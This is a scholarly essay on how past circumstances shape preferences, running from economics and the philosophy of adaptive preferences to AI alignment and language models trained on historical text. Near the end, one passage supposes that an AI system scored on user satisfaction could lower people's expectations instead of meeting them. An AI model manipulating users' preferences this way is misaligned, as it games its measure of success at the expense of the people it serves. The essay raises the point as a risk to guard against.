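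Whether the experienced listener also spends more hours on music depends on how strongly people respond to the lower price of appreciation. If they consume exactly three times as much appreciation, they listen for as long as before, and if they consume more, they listen for longer. With heroin, each use instead reduces the euphoria that later doses bring, so the price of euphoria rises and the user settles for less of it. But if demand for euphoria responds only weakly to its price, the user needs more and more heroin to produce even this smaller amount. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price causes the growing use, whereas most people assume that addiction causes the insensitivity.

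Nobody can directly observe a stock of musical skill or "euphoric capital". Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, points out that a complex enough model with stable preferences can explain any sequence of choices after the fact, and gives this kind of hidden capital as a prime example. An economist can always say that some unseen cost has changed. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are. They also point out, and Jacobs accepts, that "tastes changed" can explain anything too. Researchers can't test whether preferences are stable without assuming that people choose rationally, or test rationality without assuming stable preferences.

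The dispute is partly about where a learner should record the change. One observer of the salting household will say that its taste for salt rose from 0 to 4, while another will say that it always wanted tasty dinners and learned over years of practice to get more pleasure from salt. The second observer can keep a single reward function only by including the household's past salting in the description of its state. Either way, two households with the same kitchen and the same prices may behave differently because of what they did years ago, and a learner given only their present circumstances will misinterpret the behaviour of at least one of them.

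The two accounts make different predictions if people look ahead. A household that regards salting as an investment in future pleasure should salt less as soon as it hears that salt will become very expensive next year, since the skill will soon be worth less. A household whose taste for salt grows without its noticing has no reason to cut back until the price rises.

### Immigrants' food and movers' brands

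Migration separates past circumstances from present ones, because people with different histories come to buy from the same shops. In *Moveable Feasts*, Logan and Rhode (2010) compared the food purchases of more than 3,000 immigrant households in the United States in 1888 with current prices and with prices in each household's home country about 15 years earlier. The old and new relative prices were almost unrelated, with no correlation above 0.1, so any link between purchases and old prices could not simply reflect current prices.

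A difference of one standard deviation in a food's old relative price changed its share of the household's food budget by 0.2 standard deviations on average. If everyone had the same fixed wants, the old prices should have had no effect. Food should be a hard case for the theory that past prices shape wants, since one would expect poor families to buy whatever is cheap now. Yet the old prices still strongly influenced what families bought in a 1917 survey, more than 40 years after those prices applied.

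The direction of the effect varied. Logan and Rhode give the example of people from a place where spices were expensive. Most would have learned to cook without spices and would keep doing so after moving somewhere they were cheap. Others might have longed for spices they could not afford, and would buy a lot of them once they could. The old price shaped the first group's tastes but only limited what the second group could buy. Logan and Rhode expect the second pattern for luxuries, on which people spend a larger share of their budget as they get richer. Their data support this, with a correlation of 0.65 to 0.80 between a food's response to income and its response to the old price.

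In an earlier version of the paper, Logan and Rhode (2008) used a British government study of 7,616 American families in 1909. Prices, income and family size explained less than 30% of the variation in how families divided their food spending, averaged over the foods studied. Adding nationality raised this to more than 80%. These figures come from averages for groups of families, which hide most of the differences between individual families, so nationality would explain less of what any one family bought. Stigler and Becker could reply that nationality reflects skill in cooking particular dishes. Since people from the same country had faced the same past prices, anything else they shared, such as an inability to digest milk, might also account for part of the 1888 result. Logan and Rhode accept that some differences may be innate and claim to explain only part of people's tastes.

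People who move within a country provide a cleaner comparison. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) combined data on Americans' grocery purchases with data on where they had lived. A brand that dominates in one state may be minor in another. When people moved, their purchases immediately closed about 60% of the gap between a brand's share of purchases in the old state and its share in the new one. The other 40% took more than 20 years to shrink by half, and some of it was still detectable after 50 years.

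Suppose a brand of coffee accounts for 60% of coffee purchases in one state and 20% in another. Someone who moves from the first state to the second will buy it about 36% of the time soon after arriving. More than two decades later, they will still buy it about 28% of the time. The newcomer now faces the same prices, advertisements and store shelves as lifelong residents, so these cannot explain why the newcomer buys the brand more often.

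The immediate jump in purchases after a move shows how the same person, with the same wants, responds to new circumstances. Methods that compare circumstances need this kind of evidence because they assume a fixed reward. The slow drift afterwards breaks that assumption, so an observer who compares purchases just before and just after the move will make a smaller mistake than one who compares purchases 20 years apart. But some of the drift may not be a change in wants, because newcomers may also take time to discover local brands they would have liked all along.

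### Attitudes after German reunification

In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) asked whether 45 years of communism had changed what people wanted from the state. They used a large German survey that asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who were unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. In 1997, seven years after reunification, East Germans were between 15 and 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to choose the state. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived longest under the two systems. It had narrowed by 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

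The gap between East and West Germans has since closed more slowly. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, people who had answered all three times showed no significant further convergence after 2002. Most of the narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. Even among Germans born in the 1990s, those with an East German parent were more likely to favour the state on two of the five questions, although they had never lived under communism.

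All this would be strong evidence that circumstances shape wants if East and West Germans had been alike in 1945. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that they were not. The border followed old boundaries between states and provinces, and the regions on either side already differed:

| Before the war | Future East Germany | Future West Germany |
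|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labour force, 1925 | 47% | 36% |
| Vote for left-wing parties, December 1924 | 41% | 25% |
| Vote for the Communist Party, December 1924 | 10% | 5% |

Comparing only places near the border does not solve the problem, because the blue-collar share differed by 7 percentage points even between counties touching the border. In addition, about a fifth of the East's population moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. In later surveys, those who had left wanted a smaller role for the state than people who had always lived in the West. Their departure would have made the East more favourable to the state even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

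The larger difference among older people is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were the ones who could have chosen to leave before 1961. The same individuals' attitudes also converged between 1997 and 2002. This is harder to explain by pre-existing differences or emigration, because neither would make a person's attitudes change after reunification. Sascha Becker and colleagues conclude only that some of the effect attributed to communism may have other causes.

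Comparisons among East Germans avoid the problem of the border. Becker and colleagues describe research which found that East Germans who had suffered more pollution or religious suppression under communism later invested more in the stock market than other East Germans. But these investments could reflect beliefs about capitalism as much as wants, and so could the survey answers. Someone may ask the state to provide pensions because they value equality, because they doubt that private insurers will pay, or because they have no savings.

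### Changes within two weeks

People's answers can also change over a period too short for their circumstances to change much. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, including six cases that appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, answers to a repeated case differed from the person's usual answer 6% to 20% of the time. Answers changed most on cases with many considerations on both sides.

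This alone does not show that anyone's wants changed. Under the exponential rule, someone who chooses one patient with probability 0.9 will choose the other 10% of the time, even if their values never change. To look for a change in values, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models tended to be less similar the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

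The change was much clearer for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. For this group, predictions based on one session usually got worse over later sessions. Models trained on each person's own choices also had higher error rates for this group than for the most stable group, by up to 16 percentage points.

Many of the more stable participants came to rely on fewer considerations. They might have been getting tired, in which case a learner should ignore the change, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the change. Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone could not show which explanation was right, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. The study also gives observers of historical records a reason not to attribute every difference between two periods to whatever invention came between them.

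### Habit, switching cost or taste?

If a household goes on salting after it gets a refrigerator, there are at least three possible reasons. The cook may reach for the salt out of habit, without thinking about it. The household may prefer plain meat but not know how to cook it well, so that changing would have a one-time cost. Or it may have come to like salt. All three produce the same record, but they predict different behaviour in other situations:

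| | Habit | Switching cost | Changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour serves both kinds of meat | Takes either | Takes plain | Takes salted |
| Someone teaches the cook to prepare plain meat | Goes on salting | Stops salting | Goes on salting |
| Shops run out of salt for two weeks | May not start again | Stops if the cook has learned to do without | Starts again |

The shortage has to be brief, because a long one could change the taste itself, as Beauchamp's low-sodium diet did. The neighbour's dinner removes the need for cooking skill but not for any skill in *enjoying* salt, so it cannot distinguish Stigler and Becker's explanation from a changed taste. Switching costs are unlikely to explain the slow part of the movers' change, because trying another brand of coffee costs almost nothing.

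A household that likes salt now may have salted its food for years because it always liked the taste. To rule this out, an observer needs some households to have salted more for a reason unrelated to their tastes, such as the old prices in Logan and Rhode's study of immigrants. Households near a salt works, for example, would have paid less for salt. If they still salted more than others after everyone had a refrigerator and paid the same price, that would suggest past salting had raised *t*.

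Economists use the term *habit formation* for any model in which past consumption makes present consumption more valuable. In the kitchen example, suppose that the trouble of salting counts as 3, and that each year a household's taste for salt, *t*, moves part of the way towards 6 times the share of its meat that it salted. Two households both start with *u* = 5 and *t* = 0, but only the second has a refrigerator. The first household's log-odds of salting are 0.8*u* + *t* − 3, or 1 at the start, so it salts 73% of its meat. Salting raises *t*, which leads the household to salt more, until *t* is almost 6 and it salts nearly all its meat. The second household's log-odds are *t* − 3, so it starts by salting only 5%, and its taste for salt hardly develops.

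When the first household gets a refrigerator, its salting falls a little and settles at 93%. The second household settles at 7%. The households now have the same kitchen and the same preferences about spoilage, and both began indifferent to salt, but the difference between them will last unless something interrupts it. At the neighbour's dinner, the first household would nearly always take the salted meat, while the second would only slightly prefer it. The test would correctly detect a difference in taste, but a learner would still have to decide whether a taste that came from lacking a refrigerator should count as much as any other.

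## Which wants should count when circumstances shaped them?

A learner that puts too much salt in one household's dinner does little harm. The stakes are higher when someone has to decide whether to provide schools, clean water or legal rights to people who grew up without them and have learned to do without them.

The philosopher Jon Elster raised this question as a problem for utilitarians who think a society should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes, cannot reach them, and declares that they are too green to eat. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) points out that a utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, who thinks they are sour anyway. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster calls preferences that people adjust in this way to what they can have *adaptive preferences*.

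The household's taste for salt is a slightly different case. *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* (Mongin, 1991) distinguishes preferences that depend on a person's present state from those that depend on the available options. The household likes salt because of what it has eaten, so it will still like salt when the refrigerator first arrives. The fox dislikes the grapes because he can't reach them, and if someone lowered the vine, he might change his mind before tasting any.

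### Unconscious adjustment and character planning

Stoics and Buddhists also fit their wants to what they can have, but they do so on purpose. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it. He needs a clear distinction to justify treating the fox differently. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three possible distinctions in Elster's book and rejects them all.

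One proposed difference between the fox and the Stoic is that a blind causal process changes the fox's preference, whereas the Stoic's own strategy changes his, but that strategy is a cause too. Another is that the fox adjusts unconsciously, but people also become hungry or sleepy through an unconscious process, and nobody thinks those wants are suspect. The third is that the ordinary preferences of a planner like the Stoic follow from a higher-order preference, a preference about what to want. Colburn answers with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who hates washing the dishes but wishes she were obedient enough not to mind. That wish may itself be an adjustment to a society that offers independent women very little.

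Colburn proposes instead that the fox's preference has a *covert* explanation, one that would stop being the explanation if he knew about it. The fox cannot sincerely think "these grapes are sour because I can't reach them", whereas a Stoic can say "I stopped wanting wealth because I was never going to have any" and remain content. Another covert case is a cinema that flashes hidden pictures of ice cream during a film, which may make the audience want some without knowing why. When they find out, they either give another reason for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

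An interviewer could therefore tell people why they seem to have a preference and see whether they still stand by it. Nobody can do that with the dead, and their records may look the same whether they adjusted their wants deliberately, like a Stoic, or unconsciously, like the fox who decided the grapes were sour. Elster suggested two outward signs of unconscious adjustment. It tends to overshoot, so that people want even less than they could have, and it tends to lower their opinion of what is out of reach, whereas people who adjust deliberately raise their opinion of what they can get.

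Mongin doubts that either sign is easy to use. Nobody had tested the claim about overshooting, and many cases are mixed, such as a soldier who asks to go to the front partly in order to become braver. Ordinary utility theory also has no zero point, so it cannot be used to distinguish lowering the value of one option from raising the value of another. Under the exponential rule, for example, subtracting 2 from the value of grapes has the same effect on a choice between grapes and mice as adding 2 to the value of mice. To tell the two apart, an observer would need a third food that the fox had no reason to revalue.

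### People who have learned to expect little

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey distinguishes two objections to adaptive preferences. Elster argues that they are not autonomous, while the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry about using them to judge how well people's lives are going. Sen observes that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than people who grew up in better conditions (quoted in Gabriel 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*).

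Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to question their situation. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Satisfaction surveys before and after the programme might have suggested that it had made them worse off. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptive preferences as a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of wellbeing.

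Elster discusses a similar problem using the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people once rated farming life at 5 and factory life at 3. After industrialisation they rate farming life at 3, factory life at 4, and a fairer industrial society, which they do not have, at 8. A utilitarian who compares the 5 they gave farming life before with the 4 they give factory life now will find a loss of 1. Elster thinks these people may have become more autonomous, because they now want something they cannot get.

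But Mongin points out that Elster also tentatively proposed another criterion for autonomy, that a person's ranking of two options should not reverse when the available options change. These people reversed their ranking of farming and factory life, so this criterion counts against their autonomy even though the other counts in favour of it. The example also assumes that farmers could rate factory life before it existed, which Mongin finds puzzling because they would have had to foresee the society to come.

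### The argument for discounting

For the women in Andhra Pradesh before the programme, the argument runs as follows:

1. The women do not ask for clean water.
2. They do not ask because they have never been able to get it.
3. If people do not want something only because they could not have it, their not wanting it is no reason to keep it from them.
4. So the women's silence is no reason to leave the village without clean water.

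The third step relies on Elster's point that people's wants are supposed to guide a choice that the lack of options has already settled. Without a principle like this, anyone who deprived people for long enough would gain a justification for continuing. But the conclusion does not imply that the women secretly want clean water, or that somebody should supply it. The case for supplying it has to rest on something else, such as the diseases that dirty water carries.

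The argument against counting preferences shaped by limited options applies only when someone uses those preferences to justify withholding the missing option. A school could not defend its refusal to teach Portuguese by saying that pupils who had never heard it did not ask for it. But the argument does not discredit those pupils' love of their native language, even if they love it partly because nobody around them spoke another. This answers the common objection that limited options help cause most preferences, so discounting every preference they shaped would leave hardly any to count.

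Some adaptation is also sensible. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and proposes to identify them by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. An injured athlete who comes to love coaching has not made a mistake. Economists have modelled this kind of adjustment. In a model by Ng and Wang that Jacobs describes, a person's utility is

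*U* = *V*(*x*, *a*) − *K*(Δ*a*)

Here *V* is the satisfaction that someone with tastes *a* gets from goods *x*, and *K* is the cost of changing those tastes by Δ*a*. The person does best by adjusting their tastes until further change would cost as much as it gained. Jacobs thinks it unrealistic that people can freely choose their tastes, but accepts that unconscious processes may adjust tastes, within limits, as if people could choose them.

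Reflective endorsement does not help with Friedman's obedient wife, because she endorses her obedience for the same reasons that she is obedient. An adaptation that was sensible under a constraint can also become harmful when the constraint goes away. George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled workers in a dangerous industry who persuade themselves that their job is safe, which spares them years of fear. When safety equipment later becomes available, they see no need to buy it. Jacobs reports that, in the model, safety regulations can make people better off in such cases. A learner that copied the workers' earlier indifference to danger would repeat their mistake.

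### Whether the people concerned have adapted at all

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, rejects the assumption that deprived people have usually stopped wanting anything better. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose something if it is available and one knows enough about it, and a desire as a felt yearning. On this account, the fox in the fable of the sour grapes stopped yearning for the grapes but always preferred them, because he would have jumped for them at any time if he could have reached them.

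Baber applies this to Jayamma, another of Nussbaum's examples, who hauled bricks at a kiln for very low pay and did not complain. Nussbaum thought Jayamma lacked a sense of herself as a person with rights. Baber replies that Jayamma had seen what happened to other women in her position and sensibly did not waste energy getting upset. She ranked a better job first, her present job without frustration second, and her present job with frustration last. Since the better job was out of reach, she chose the second option. A utilitarian who counts preferences properly would therefore have good reason to offer her a better job.

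Nussbaum and Baber also disagree about why the women in Andhra Pradesh began to protest. Nussbaum thinks the programme changed entrenched preferences, and Baber thinks it told the women about options they would have chosen all along. Either account would explain the protests. Installing a tap before the programme began would have been more informative. If the women had used it at once, Baber's explanation would have been the better one, at least for water.

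The philosopher Serene Khader worries that outsiders who discount people's preferences will treat them as passive victims. A review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes three mistakes she thinks outsiders make. They assume that people making the best of a bad situation want that situation. They overlook trade-offs that other people impose, as when a woman risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could endanger her income and physical safety. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

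Khader still thinks that some adaptive preferences call for intervention. She defines adaptive preferences as those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that do not support it, and that people might give up after discussion and experience of better conditions. They need not be unconscious or irrational. Khader wants public institutions to work out with the people concerned what a flourishing life would involve and what prevents it.

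The reviewer objects that when someone has chosen sensibly from bad options, only the options need to change, so it is odd to call the preference adaptive. The reviewer also thinks Khader infers too much from the harm done by telling people they lack autonomy, since such a statement could be disrespectful or useless and still be true. Khader admits that some people would not choose to flourish even after discussion, and that these cases are difficult for her theory.

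### What would people want if the constraint were gone?

Baber's account and Khader's definition both suggest asking what someone would want without the constraint. This test is simple for Jayamma, because one can offer her a better job. It becomes ambiguous when living under the constraint has changed the person.

The household whose taste for salt rises the more it salts would settle at salting 93% of its meat if its refrigerator came after years of preserving, but at 7% if it had owned one from the beginning. Both figures describe what the household would want without the constraint, and it would end up content with its dinners either way. The outcome can also depend on how the constraint ends. If the household's taste moves halfway each year towards the level that its current salting supports, a single year without any salt just before the refrigerator arrives would be enough to send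 it towards 7% instead of 93%.

Jacobs reviews several rules that economists have proposed for such cases. Burton Weisbrod suggested in 1977 that one option counts as better than another only if the person would prefer it whichever of the two they started with. This rule cannot rank salted and plain meat, because each household prefers what it is used to. Thomas Marschak objected that requiring such agreement would rule out any action that truly changes tastes. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker had earlier suggested using the preferences that people settle into in the long run, but this household can settle into either of two preferences.

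In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way. Some also change what people care about. Becoming a parent often does both. Paul imagines someone who could become a vampire. All of this person's friends have become vampires and say they love it, but a human cannot work out from vampires' reports whether to join them. Paul concludes that people facing such a choice can only decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, because they cannot rely on imagining how good each outcome would be for them.

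Lifting a constraint can change what a person wants. A woman who learns to read at forty may say that she always wanted to, but her schooling helped shape the person who says so. Her testimony alone cannot show that she wanted to read before she learned. Likewise, the contentment of someone who never went to school cannot show that schooling would be worthless to them.

This difficulty is smaller for some goods than for others. People who have never had a tap know what water is, and drinking from one does not change who they are. If people with and without clean water would both choose it, Weisbrod's rule gives a clear answer. The rule is least helpful for changes in religion, family life or ambition, where those who have changed and those who have not may both be glad to be as they are.

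### Values and ways of living

Technology can transform a whole society's values as well as one person's. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) trace one account of this to the American philosopher John Dewey, who argued that people form provisional goals as they act and revise them in response to the results.

Building on Dewey, Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina described values in a 2022 paper on technology and value change as tools for evaluating situations, which people carry over from earlier experience. These tools normally work well enough that nobody needs to examine them. When a new technology creates a situation where people can't use their existing values to decide what to do, they have to inquire into what matters.

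Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three possible results. People may reach a new judgement about the case without changing the general value, they may adjust the general value, or a new value may emerge. A household that decides wiretaps invade its privacy has applied an old value to a new case. If it comes to think of privacy as control over information rather than being out of sight, it has adjusted the value. Sustainability is a plausible example of a value that emerged because industry created problems for which older values were inadequate.

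If this is right, there may be no hidden fact about what people in 1850 would have wanted from a technology they had never considered, because their values were answers to the problems they had. But the account needs a way to judge whether a value has solved a problem well, since a belief in natural hierarchy can settle disputes effectively in a society that keeps slaves.

The historian Ian Morris offers a broader explanation in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argues that the way a society gets its energy determines how large and how hierarchical it can be, and that competition then favours the values that suit that kind of society. He summarises the typical attitudes in each kind of society roughly like this:

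| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political inequality | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Wealth inequality | Bad | Good | Middling |
| Gender inequality | Middling | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Middling | Middling to bad | Bad |

Morris recalls visiting a Greek village in 1982 and meeting an old man riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. Someone asked why she was not riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris takes this as a glimpse of farmers' values, which seemed ordinary to the couple and shocking to the visitors.

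According to Mongin, Elster holds that an institution's benefits do not explain why it exists unless some mechanism connects the two. Morris offers a mechanism, which is that societies with unsuitable values should lose out to their rivals. But the fit between a society's values and its circumstances is loose. Classical Athens lived largely by farming, yet its male citizens prized political equality.

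The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in a reply printed in the same book, distinguishes the values people hold from what is valuable. The man with the donkey presumably thought that the arrangement was right, not that it was useful for growing crops. If farmers came to believe that their values were only useful, they might stop holding those values. Even a complete explanation of why farmers accepted the authority of husbands would not show whether husbands ought to have had it.

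Morris replied that only people can hold values and that people must get energy somehow, so nobody can judge values from outside every system for getting it. But scientists also depend on a food supply, and their findings are not true only for people who share it. Korsgaard's distinction applies to modern values as well. If the old man's opinion gains no special authority from being a product of farming, the visitors' opinion gains none from being a product of coal and oil.

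### Aligning AI with people's preferences

Gabriel applies several of these worries to the proposal that an AI system should satisfy the preferences people reveal in their behaviour. People sometimes choose things that harm them, and some of their preferences are malicious or about how others should live. Because people can adapt to discrimination by expecting little, a system that satisfies their preferences could entrench that discrimination. Behaviour also provides little evidence of what people prefer in rare situations such as emergencies, which may matter a great deal morally.

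Gabriel compares revealed preferences with five other targets a system could follow: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, or moral values. Correcting for missing information would help workers who do not know that their job is dangerous. It would not remove every harmful preference, because a fully informed person can still want to hurt someone. Aiming at interests such as health and education avoids relying on adapted wants, but it does not settle whose interests should come first when they conflict.

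He therefore favours principles that combine these considerations, for example by letting people direct a system within limits that protect others. Because reasonable people disagree about which moral theory is true, he thinks designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than search for the one true theory and build it in. These principles might come from what moral traditions already share, such as support for human rights, from asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, or from combining many people's views by a fair procedure.

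In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and may be unable to measure those values on one scale. A single reward function can therefore misrepresent even one person, except in narrow tasks where that person is willing to trade off all the values involved. It also becomes unclear what it means to align a system with someone whose preferences change or differ between contexts.

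One proposal is that each system should meet standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by everyone the system affects. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant rather than to maximise its user's satisfaction. In the salting household, it might mention that the refrigerator has made salting unnecessary, offer to cook a plain dish, and go on salting if the household still asked for it. It would not have to decide whether the household's real preference was 93% or 7%.

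Negotiation does not remove the problem of adaptation, because people bring their adapted wants to it. Before the government programme, the women in Andhra Pradesh might have agreed to standards that left out clean water. Choosing principles without knowing one's own position offers some protection, since people who might turn out to be among the worst off have a reason to protect them. But real negotiators know their positions, and some have learned not to ask for much.

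An AI system can also change what people want while trying to serve them. In 1954, the economist John Harsanyi argued that a community must divide its resources between satisfying people's wants and changing them. Jacobs notes critics' objection that this would let powerful groups manipulate everyone else. A system that scores well whenever its users are satisfied has the same two options, and lowering their expectations may be easier than meeting them.

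Kanwal and Tran propose treating people's preferences as part of the situation that a system affects, and limiting how the system may influence those preferences. Among other conditions, the system should not manipulate people, and they should endorse the resulting values on reflection. These two conditions have to work together, because a system that needed only its users' endorsement could shape what they endorse, just as the wife in Friedman's example came to approve of her own obedience.

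## What do language models learn from records of the past?

A language model learns from text, much of which people wrote under circumstances that have since changed. In the main stage of its training, the model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word. Its *loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. The average loss is lowest when the model gives each word the probability with which people wrote it in that context, so this training is behavioural cloning applied to writing.

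Suppose a model trains on household diaries from 1850, and 98% of the entries about fresh meat go on to say the family salted it. A model that predicts salting with probability 0.98 has the lowest possible average loss at that point, about 0.1 using natural logarithms. The loss is the same whether the families liked salt or only wanted to preserve their meat, so this part of the training does not favour either explanation.

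But people also write down their reasons, and a model trained to predict "so that it would last until spring" may learn something about spoilage. Records of unusual conditions also help, though rare ones have little effect on the average loss. For example, if one entry in 1,000 describes a hard frost, a household that cares only about preservation might salt half its meat then. A model that still gives salting a 98% probability would have an expected loss 1.3 nats higher on that entry, which raises its average loss by only 0.0013. A large model may well learn the exception, but learning almost any common pattern first would reduce its loss more. Writers also tend to leave out what their readers already know, as Lessig noted of the American framers. Next-word prediction therefore sometimes rewards separating wants from constraints, but does not require it.

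Researchers can shift a language model from one period to another by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) trained copies of a model on text from single years, then subtracted the original model's weights from each copy's. Adding the average of the 2015 and 2020 differences to the original gave a model that recognised political affiliation in text from the years between with a score of 0.78 out of 1. Models trained on either end year scored about 0.69, and models trained on the same year as the test text scored 0.83. But each difference combines everything that changed in people's writing, including new words, events and opinions, so the method doesn't separate what people wanted from their circumstances.

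### Nine centuries of values

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worry that AI systems trained on present-day opinions will entrench present-day moral mistakes. They want systems to learn from history how values change. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train 18 versions of Llama 3, an openly available model, two for each of nine centuries. Each version stands in for the people of its century. The researchers converted each model's answers to a questionnaire into 19 numbers, such as how strongly it favours loyalty or avoids deception, and counted two models as similar if their numbers were in similar proportions.

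The framework sets three tasks, each of which moves forward one century at a time. In the first, a learner receives the current century's preferences and has to follow them. In the second, it receives the same preferences but has to predict the values of later centuries. In the third, its answers also influence the simulated people, and it scores well if their values come close to those of later centuries.

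Qiu and colleagues tested learners that trained on current preferences and learners that first extended the trend in preferences over time. For example, if the simulated people rejected an answer in one century (−1) and preferred it in the next (+1), a straight line predicts +3 for the century after that, so the learner trains on three copies of the newer preference. Another version fits a curve to three centuries of preferences and predicts preferences two centuries ahead. The table shows the better of two variants of each method, for two standard training techniques. RLHF first learns a reward from the preferences, while DPO adjusts the model to fit them directly.

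| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Co-evolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences, RLHF | 4.3 | 23.3 | 38.6 |
| Straight line, RLHF | 6.2 | 27.2 | failed |
| Curve, RLHF | 6.8 | 29.5 | failed |
| Current preferences, DPO | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Straight line, DPO | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Curve, DPO | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Extending the trend improved predictions of future values with RLHF but made them slightly worse with DPO, the more accurate technique, so the best predictions came from DPO without it. The curve did best on the third task, by a small margin. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. They also found that their models for different centuries gave similar answers about basic morality, so part of each score is easy to earn. One likely reason for the similarity is that Llama 3 had already learned from modern text before it was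 trained on anything from the thirteenth century.

### Can a trend show what changed?

Even a perfect forecast of a trend would not show whether people's wants or their conditions had changed. Suppose two towns, where *u* stays at 5, salt less of their meat each decade. In the first, *t* stays at 0, but ice gets cheaper, so salting does less and less to keep meat edible. In the second, nobody has ice, but people gradually come to dislike salt, so *t* falls by 1 each decade.

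| | Cheaper ice | Changing taste |
|---|---|---|
| First decade | 98% | 98% |
| Second decade | 95% | 95% |
| Third decade | 88% | 88% |
| Fourth decade | 73% | 73% |
| Fifth decade | 50% | 50% |
| Sixth decade | 50% | 27% |
| Fifth decade, if everyone gets a refrigerator | 50% | 2% |

Extending the trend in log-odds from the first four decades correctly predicts the fifth for both towns. In the sixth decade, the percentage stops changing in the first town because plain meat already keeps as well as salted meat. Refrigerators in the fifth decade would make no difference in the first town but would nearly end salting in the second. A learner that saw only the percentages could not tell which town they came from.

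ProgressGym tries to keep technology out of its questions by using only "timeless" ones, which could have been asked at any point in the past millennium, but the answers can still depend on circumstances. One question is whether it is more important to be a team player than to express oneself. A villager who needs the neighbours' help with the harvest might say yes, and a grandchild who earns a wage in town might say no, even if they value independence equally. The texts have no notes on their social context, so a learner cannot easily correct for such differences.

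A trend can also come from a change in which records survive. Qiu and colleagues warn that the mix of sources varies between centuries, so a shift from sermons to court records, for example, could look like a loss of faith. They doubt that extending old trends can produce new moral concepts. Such concepts matter if values sometimes emerge in response to new problems, as van de Poel and Kudina argue. The framework measures progress by closeness to later centuries, so a learner scores the same whether people changed their minds for good reasons or only adapted to new conditions.

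### Models that stop in 1913 and 1930

If someone asks an ordinary language model what a household of 1850 would do with a refrigerator, it may draw on accounts of what households later did with them. A model trained only on older text has far fewer such accounts to draw on. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Researchers can describe a later invention to such a model and compare its predictions with what happened. Luo and colleagues suggest testing models this way on later events in general.

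The test works only if the models have no prior information about the outcome. Luo and colleagues asked each model about historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some further information. One version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. Talkie's figures were 34.5% and 0.0%, though the second rose to 0.9% under a looser standard that ignored the year. Levine and colleagues also report that Talkie has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running publication that the library had dated by its first volume.

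Luo and colleagues point out that when modern material leaks into a model trained on old text, modern values are harder to detect than modern events. Talkie learned to converse partly from ratings by a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier version spoke in lists after this training. The same process could have made its moral judgements more modern. TypewriterLM's developers tried to avoid this by building its example answers from words in old source passages and a short list of common function words.

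Excluding modern text from training makes a model more faithful to old writing, but does not make it infer why people wrote what they did. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and warns that they reproduce the period's prejudices, including antisemitic statements. Next-word prediction rewards reproducing such statements regardless of what led people to write them.

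### How well do models represent the past?

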